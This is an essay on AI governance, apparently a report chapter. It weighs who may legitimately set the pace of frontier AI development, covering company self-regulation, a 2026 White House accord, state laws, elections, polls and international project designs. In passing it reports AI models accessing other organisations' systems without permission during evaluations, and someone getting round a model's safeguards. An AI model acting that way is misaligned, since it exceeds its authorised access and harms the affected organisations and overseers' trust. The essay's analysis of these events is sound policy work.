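Nobody elected the executives who decide when to train the next frontier model. Karpf, who studies political communication, believes Amodei's worries are sincere but thinks AI companies should not set the pace, because each has so much money at stake. That objection would apply even if Amodei had picked the right speed, since people can make good decisions that they have no right to make.

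A decision-maker is legitimate if the people affected have good reason to accept its right to decide, even when they dislike the result. Three tests help to judge whether a decision-maker is legitimate.

- *Consent.* The people affected, or representatives they chose, have agreed to let this body decide and can change their minds.
- *Accountability.* Someone can overturn a bad decision and punish or remove those who made it.
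- *A fair and competent process.* The people deciding understand the subject, have no stake in the outcome, listen to those who would lose, and give their reasons in public.

### The case against self-regulation

Karpf says Amodei has only ever asked for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as mandatory testing of the kind it already does. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it. Anthropic did something like this in February, when it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short.

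Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company unless the government backs them, as it does bank supervisors. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its misleading accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001.

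Critics call the general problem regulatory capture, when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Even without bribery, a regulator that relies on companies for information, staff and money may come to share their views, and big companies may welcome expensive rules that small competitors can't afford. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the largest developers and kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers. The secrecy makes capture hard to rule out, though it doesn't prove it.

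Amodei has good answers to part of this. By November he was asking Congress for a law that would let a government agency block his models, which goes beyond self-regulation. The law he wants would also require a much longer waiting period than the one Anthropic has adopted, so it would restrict his company more than its own policy does. And a rule can benefit the public as well as the company that proposed it. A strict braking standard, for example, helps a carmaker that already has good brakes, but it also protects pedestrians.

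The comparison with Enron is unfair to METR, which has published findings Anthropic can't have welcomed. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. The comparison fits Accenture better, since Accenture is also evaluating Anthropic and makes money by helping businesses use AI.

A company also needs less permission to slow itself down than to set the pace for everyone, whether through an agreement or by helping to write the law. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, its customers wait and its investors may lose money, but its rivals can carry on. However, going fast can affect everyone too. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. Karpf's objection therefore counts against Huang's advice that each company should set its own pace at least as much as against Amodei's plan.

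### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, as did the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control.

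1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. *An internal check.* A separate team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside check.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
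4. *Board oversight.* An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The passage about hacking followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

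The four layers would be a sensible design if someone outside the company could enforce them. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) says companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The accord also sets no level of risk at which a company must stop.

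The internal layers depend on executives who are willing to hear bad news. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee could overrule such executives in most companies, but it would have less power at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors.

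When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." However, the accord allows that its steps may one day become law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These officials answer to an elected president, so they have a better claim to set the pace than the companies do, though Trump opposes a slowdown.

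### What the law requires

Some American states already have binding rules for frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), describes the laws in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the one in Illinois. The table compares these state laws with the accord and two bills in Congress.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must do | Direct effect on pace |
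|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Set up the four layers of control | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Follow similar rules and, from 2028, have a yearly independent audit | None |
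| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Blocked in the Senate in September | Meet federal safety standards and give the board early access to models | At least 45 days between access and release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Stop building superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | A pause in advanced development |

Illinois makes the accord's outside check a legal duty. The state laws also give the public information that the accord lets companies keep private. But none of them limits how fast companies can build, and the fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The revenue threshold addresses one worry about capture, because it spares small competitors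 the cost.

State legislators have the consent of their own voters, but a law passed in California can change what people in Ohio can use, which is one argument for a single federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senators negotiating a separate draft also wanted to override state laws, but they wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models too (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate approach is much better, because a federal law that cancelled the state rules and put little in their place would have the consent of more voters but leave companies less accountable.

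On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for every senator's consent to pass his bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Cruz said the bill gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". His concern about accountability is reasonable, because a company needs somewhere to appeal if a regulator wrongly blocks its model. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price.

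Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill's list of precursor traits would cover systems already in use. If so, the bill has a serious fault, but Congress would still have the right to pass it after open debate, and voters could elect another Congress to repeal it.

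### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The Associated Press reported that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The new Congress does not meet until January, so the election had changed no federal AI law by early December.

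The election did make an AI law more likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He expects a law in the first few months of 2027 that makes testing and approval compulsory for the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. If Trump vetoed it, Democrats would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him, which on those figures means winning over 11 Republican senators and 29 representatives.

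It is unclear whether voters asked for such a law. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that local voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. But Hashim doubts that AI decided many people's votes outside certain local contests. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about noise and electricity bills, and may have no opinion on how fast Anthropic trains its models.

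The industry's spending achieved little. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), supports light regulation of AI and received $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. It lost its biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By Gage's count, groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by groups like Leading the Future. In February Anthropic had promised $20 million to Public First Action, which favours regulation. AI companies and their leaders had therefore paid for advertising on both sides before people voted.

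### What people say about pace

Polls measure public opinion on AI more directly than elections do. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose speed. The question is useful because it includes a tradeoff, but it doesn't mention cures or Chinese competition, and mentioning either might have changed some answers.

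The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at the same time, about two in three thought nobody should build superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that policy, so its poll deserves more caution than Gallup's, though the results are broadly consistent.

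Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people often have to agree on a goal before anyone will work out the details. One missing detail is what counts as strong buy-in. It could mean a majority in one country, a vote in every country, or the absence of serious opposition. A majority in one country might support superintelligence years before serious opposition to it ended.

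AI researchers are more divided than the public. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. They answered in late 2023, before AI did much of the work of AI research, so their views may have changed.

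Many people also distrust those now in charge. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These answers help explain why several AI leaders would rather give the job to a new body.

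### Experts, rivals and the rest of the world

Hassabis's model for a standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, but the law requires most of them to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules and can overturn its punishments. Some critics still say the firms have captured it. An AI standards body would also need a public agency above it, because without one it would be little more than the White House accord with better staffing.

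Musk's plan would have competitors examine each new model. Few people understand a frontier model better than a rival company's engineers, but the public has not chosen them, and nobody could easily punish them for a false alarm. They could still provide useful evidence to someone else who makes the decision.

Nadella's demand for a broad group of countries, companies and academics is mainly about consent. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so even a perfect American law would give no say to most of the people a catastrophe or a cure would affect. But a broad group may not be representative. Someone has to choose its members, and a seat for Microsoft would not give a farmer in Kenya any influence.

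International institutions could include that farmer's government. In 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses the evidence but cannot order a company to do anything. Any stronger body would have trouble enforcing a limit against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both can veto Security Council action. Such a body would also count the agreement of undemocratic governments as the agreement of their people.

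| Who decides | Whose consent they have | Who can correct them | Quality of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Investors, staff and customers | Owners and, usually after harm, courts | Very well informed, but with money at stake |
| National governments | Their own voters, in democracies | Voters and courts | Mostly public, but short of technical staff |
| Expert bodies | Only what a legislature gives them | A public agency, if the law provides one | Well informed, but may depend on industry |
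| International institutions | Member governments | Member governments, with difficulty | Broad, but slow and easy to block |

Democratic governments have the best claim of the four to set a limit, because people can vote them out. Some of their weaknesses are also easier to fix than a company's. An agency can hire engineers and pay outside testers, but a company can't give the public a vote on its plans without handing over some of its power. OpenAI itself wrote in June that choices about governing frontier AI belong to "democratic processes". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that the federal government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. People in other countries would still have no vote, which is a reason to keep national limits open to an international agreement later.

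### The time it takes to ask

Good procedure is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add those rules along the way. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that US senators from both parties were discussing a safety bill in September 2026 but doubted they could even introduce one before the election.

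Suppose Hashim is right and Congress passes a law in March 2027. If an agency then needs a year to consult the public and write detailed rules, the rules would take effect in spring 2028. At twice the old rate of progress, AI would by then have advanced as much as it used to in more than two and a half years. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, before the rules would take effect.

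One of the best arguments for a slower pace is that if developers carry on at full speed while legislators deliberate, the companies will have made the decision before anyone votes. The journalist Casey Newton warns that Congress debated social media for years after 2016 and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the task to judges and juries, and that AI is moving much faster (Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026)). On this view, a slowdown protects people's right to choose the pace, even if they choose a fast one.

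Others reply that delay is also a decision, and that nobody has consented to it. Patients who die while a legislature holds hearings have as much at stake as anyone, and a rival country may go ahead without hearings. If builders had to wait for strong public support, a determined minority might be able to block them forever. Some people who want safety rules are also impatient, because they want limits on AI in place soon. Warner stripped his bill down so that it could pass quickly, because an imperfect rule in 2026 might do more good than a carefully negotiated one in 2028.

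Legislatures can act quickly when they are frightened. In 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Schatz said that senators should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. But waiting for a catastrophe is a terrible way to get laws passed faster, and laws written in a panic tend to give officials broad powers with few checks.

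What happens by default while people decide matters a great deal, because both speed and delay can do irreversible harm. Congress could reduce the danger by passing a modest limit that expires after a year unless renewed. This would delay developers somewhat to give voters more time to decide, and nobody could extend the limit just by prolonging the debate. The law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

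## How do these choices limit one another?

A one-year limit on AI development would give voters time to decide on the pace, but it would also shorten America's lead over China. If the limit halved the speed of American development for that year, it would cause a six-month delay, equal to Amodei's lower estimate of the entire lead. Taking more time to consult voters now may therefore leave less time for safety work later.

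### How one choice narrows the next

Restricting access to a dangerous model reduces misuse, because fewer people can try to get round its safeguards. But somebody has to choose who gets access, and everyone else depends on that choice. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told White House officials on 12 June that it had found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The government responded by barring all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found this rule so complicated to obey that it withdrew both models from everyone. The government's decision about safety therefore cut off users abroad who had no say in it. The Stimson Center warns that countries that lose access this way may turn to Chinese AI, which would leave Washington with less influence over how safely they use it.

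A developer that has people check its AI's work loses its lead over a rival that doesn't. Suppose the rival needs six months to reach the point where the careful developer is today. If checking makes the careful developer half as fast as its rival, the rival catches up after twelve months. If both developers' AI becomes ten times faster but each check takes as long as before, the careful developer moves at an eleventh of its rival's speed, and a six-month lead lasts less than seven months. The careful developer must drop its checks or accept losing its lead, unless a law or an agreement makes the rival check its AI's work too.

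The time available also affects how much alignment research people have to hand over to AI. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) expects about ten years for safety work if governments cooperate internationally, one to three years if the US government acts alone, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its lead over competitors to use. The company would then have to hand the work to AI quickly, in what might be a "janky" way, and rely on AI more than in the other scenarios despite having less time to check whether it can be trusted.

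Some choices make others easier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a future in which the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, close in meaning to powerful AI) decides what happens next for everyone else. This becomes more likely the faster capabilities grow, so a slower pace would help spread power and leave more time for safety. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", relies on a slower pace for both purposes. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the United States and China would verify each other's restraint and delay superintelligence until 2040, using the time to solve alignment and spread power widely. One of the plan's proponents told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years" rather than one.

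### One project or several?

The five choices would look very different if a government ran the only frontier project. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for nationalization on the grounds that oligarchs should not control something so dangerous, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against it.

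In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares three ways to organise frontier development in the West. It could be run by companies, by one country, or by a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. Belfield ranks these options on seven properties that people should want such a project to have. In the table, 1 is best.

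| Property | Meaning | Companies | One country | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders can't steal the AI | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the AI until rigorous tests show that it is safe and aligned | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It doesn't set off a race that encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
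| Peaceful | It doesn't provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge are unlikely to turn the AI against other people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Companies rank last on safety because shareholders and competitors push them to deploy quickly, and because they don't bear all the harm they cause. A national project could impose the strictest security, with vetted staff working in windowless rooms. But it would concentrate power in one government, and other countries might fear an attack and respond by racing or making threats. Including allies in the project would make it harder to plan an attack in secret. Allies would also bring money, engineers, energy and most of the chip supply chain, which should give the partnership a large enough lead to spend more time on safety.

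The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties and last on feasibility. Feasibility deserves extra weight because a project that never starts provides none of the other benefits. The project's high rankings for legitimacy and limiting misuse also depend on allies being able to restrain the US government, but Belfield expects it to make the final decisions after consulting them. Allies could threaten to leave, but he doubts that those in East Asia would risk losing American military protection.

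Belfield's case also depends on frontier training becoming too expensive for almost any company. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations he treated as the frontier. It also raised $81 billion from investors in one share sale. Companies therefore need government money less than he expected, although governments may still want more control.

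In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concludes instead that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good. With only one project, no competitor would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models. A few people could more easily keep those models for themselves or secretly make them loyal to one leader. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American model weights, so the United States might not gain a longer lead.

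A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but Forethought thinks good regulation could achieve much of the same reduction without a merger. Its researchers also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, or that regulation will fail, could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

Forethought has since published an argument for the other side. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies, but only with limits on American control. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win routine decisions. Releasing weights or changing a model's basic aims would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders.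 Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights and be able to shut down the project's data centres.

Those limits address Belfield's main weakness, because allies could block a decision, not just object to it. They also make the project harder to create, since an American government would have to give up control it could otherwise keep. In its 2024 note, Forethought argues that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a central project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

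### Four actors with different powers

No actor controls all five choices. The table shows what four of the actors can do, and which option probably suits each best if the others don't change what they are doing.

| Actor | What it controls | What it can't control | Best option if others don't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer | Its training schedule, its safeguards and who gets its models | Its rivals' speed, and the law | Slow down by less than its lead |
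| A developer that is behind | How carefully it checks its models, and whether it publishes their weights | The leader's speed | Go faster, and cut checks that customers can't see |
| The US government | American law, chip exports and foreign access to American models | China's decisions, and weights that people have already downloaded | Protect the lead, and avoid rules that cost much speed |
| A state with no frontier developer | How people there use AI, and what the state buys | How developers train models, and whether it keeps access to them | Use several suppliers, including Chinese open models |

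A leading developer can use its lead to take more time for safety work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. But a developer that slows down by more than its lead loses both the lead and much of its influence over other developers.

When the leading developer pauses out of caution, a developer that is behind gets a chance to catch up. The developer that is behind can copy safety methods that others have published, so it need not be reckless. But it has little commercial reason to pay for checks that delay its models and that no customer will notice. It may also publish its models' weights to win users from a leader that charges for access.

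President Trump wants America to stay ahead, so his government has reason to reject a limit that applies only to American companies. The government can cut off foreign users at short notice when a model looks dangerous. That reduces the immediate risk, but every cut-off gives other countries a reason not to depend on American AI.

States without a frontier developer mostly regulate how people use AI, because the companies that build it are elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22% of the provisions they studied were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. If a small state imposed such a requirement alone, developers might leave rather than comply. In *cut off*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht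 points out that computing power is scarce and each new customer is expensive to serve, so developers have less reason to make concessions for another market.

Some of these states have more power than others. A Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and several East Asian countries produce essential parts of the supply chain. These countries could withhold their goods, but one that did so alone would be exposed to American retaliation. Forethought therefore suggests that they form a coalition before bargaining with Washington.

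### How sensible choices can leave everyone worse off

If each actor takes its best option, the trailing developer catches up, and the leader cuts short its safety work to stay ahead. The US government sees a closer race and becomes even less willing to impose a limit. Other countries, unsure of their access to American models, adopt open Chinese models, which their developers can't withdraw if they prove dangerous.

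All four then do badly by their own standards. The leader gets less time for safety than it wanted. The developer trailing it gains little ground, because the leader has sped up too. The American government loses some of the influence it wanted to protect, and the other states depend on models that developers tested less carefully than those states would have liked. All four might prefer a bargain in which every developer faced the same limit and the American government guaranteed access to countries that helped to enforce it, but none of them can arrange that alone.

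*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a bargain would hold. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, a state that races alone always wins, and the loser gets nothing. A win without a catastrophe is worth 1 point.

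| What happens | Points if a catastrophe costs 1 | Points if a catastrophe costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.18 each |
| One state races alone | 0.70 for it, −0.15 for the other | 0.25 for it, −0.60 for the other |

If a state loses 1 point in a catastrophe, it does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 points each instead of the 0.50 they would get by both pausing. If it loses 4 points, neither state wants to break a joint pause, because racing alone would bring only 0.25, but each would still race if it expected the other to. States stop gaining from breaking a joint pause when the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 2.3 times the value of winning.

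Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leading state pauses and the one behind races. The leader is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while its rival sees a small chance to overtake and worries less about the danger. An appeal to common interests would probably fail here, because the state behind would pause only if it believed that the risk was higher or that losing would not leave it at the winner's mercy.

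### Tradeoffs that better tools could ease

Verification helps most in the right-hand column of the table, where both states want to keep a pause and only need to know that the other is keeping it. In the left-hand column, they would also need a penalty for cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the world had 10 million such chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000, about five times the number of H100s needed for a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations. The untraced chips would be much less useful if scattered among many owners.

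Better security would make it easier to share AI with allies while protecting it from theft. It would also weaken one argument for a single project, since several companies could each be safe from spies. But Belfield expects the strictest security rules, such as intrusive vetting and a ban on personal devices at work, to slow research and drive some staff away.

Faster safety research would let developers reach the same level of safety with a shorter delay. AI could do much of this research, but it could also speed up capability research. A developer would gain time only if it gave safety research a larger share of the AI's help, or if the alignment problems became easier more quickly than the models became dangerous.

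Stronger defences would reduce the need to restrict access. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. Hospitals and power companies could improve their cybersecurity, and suppliers of biological materials could screen their customers. As *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* points out, screening works even against someone who uses an open model. It also doesn't require anyone to decide who may use AI. But the Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind closed ones, and reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of America's cybersecurity agency.

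The United States could also make its lead less frightening to other countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how it could show that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them, for example by instructing its models to respect their sovereignty. Foreign governments would need some way to check that the instructions were real and that no president could secretly change them.

### Tradeoffs that would remain

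Better tools can't resolve disagreements about what people should want. Even if inspectors could find every chip, a patient with a fatal illness could still oppose a five-year delay that a parent worried about future generations would support.

The same is true of power. Forethought asks whether people should prefer a world in which America is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Research could improve the estimates of both risks, but people would still have to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. An American may think it fair to give Washington 52% of the vote, while someone in Kenya, which would not be a founding member, may reject any arrangement in which one country has a veto.

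Some people value having a say in the decision for its own sake, so they might reject a project run by experts even if it were safer and cured diseases sooner. A better way of consulting the public might change their minds, but a better test for alignment would not.

### Are the tradeoffs overstated?

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that AI can be made safer without being slowed down. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if they have to. They recommend reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, and more government testing. They would spend an "almost unlimited" amount of public money on this, because the cost would be tiny compared with the stakes.

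Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, similarly object to choosing between concentrating AI in a few companies and letting powerful open models spread without proper oversight. They want to combine serious safety work with decentralised innovation.

We can test this view by asking how long each measure would delay a developer. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Neither that rule nor a ban on punishing employees who report a serious danger would delay a model. Audits take more work, but a company can prepare for them while it trains a model. Governments that neglect these measures because they fear losing a race give up safety and gain almost no time.

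The argument fails for measures that work by taking time. A 90-day wait before a model helps to build its successor slows development by design. Requiring a doctor or an engineer to approve each decision also slows work, and withholding a model from the public leaves some people without it. *Radical Optionality* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, concedes in its summary that security and innovation are "sometimes in tension".

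Light measures can still make strict ones less burdensome. If a regulator already knew how companies tested their models, it could give careful companies a shorter wait and exempt low-risk models. Without that information, it might have to choose between a crude limit and no limit.

But preparation is useful only if a government finishes it in time. Winter and Bullock themselves say that building the capacity to regulate takes years. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, Congress may have to decide on a speed limit in the same year that its regulators start collecting the information they need to set one.
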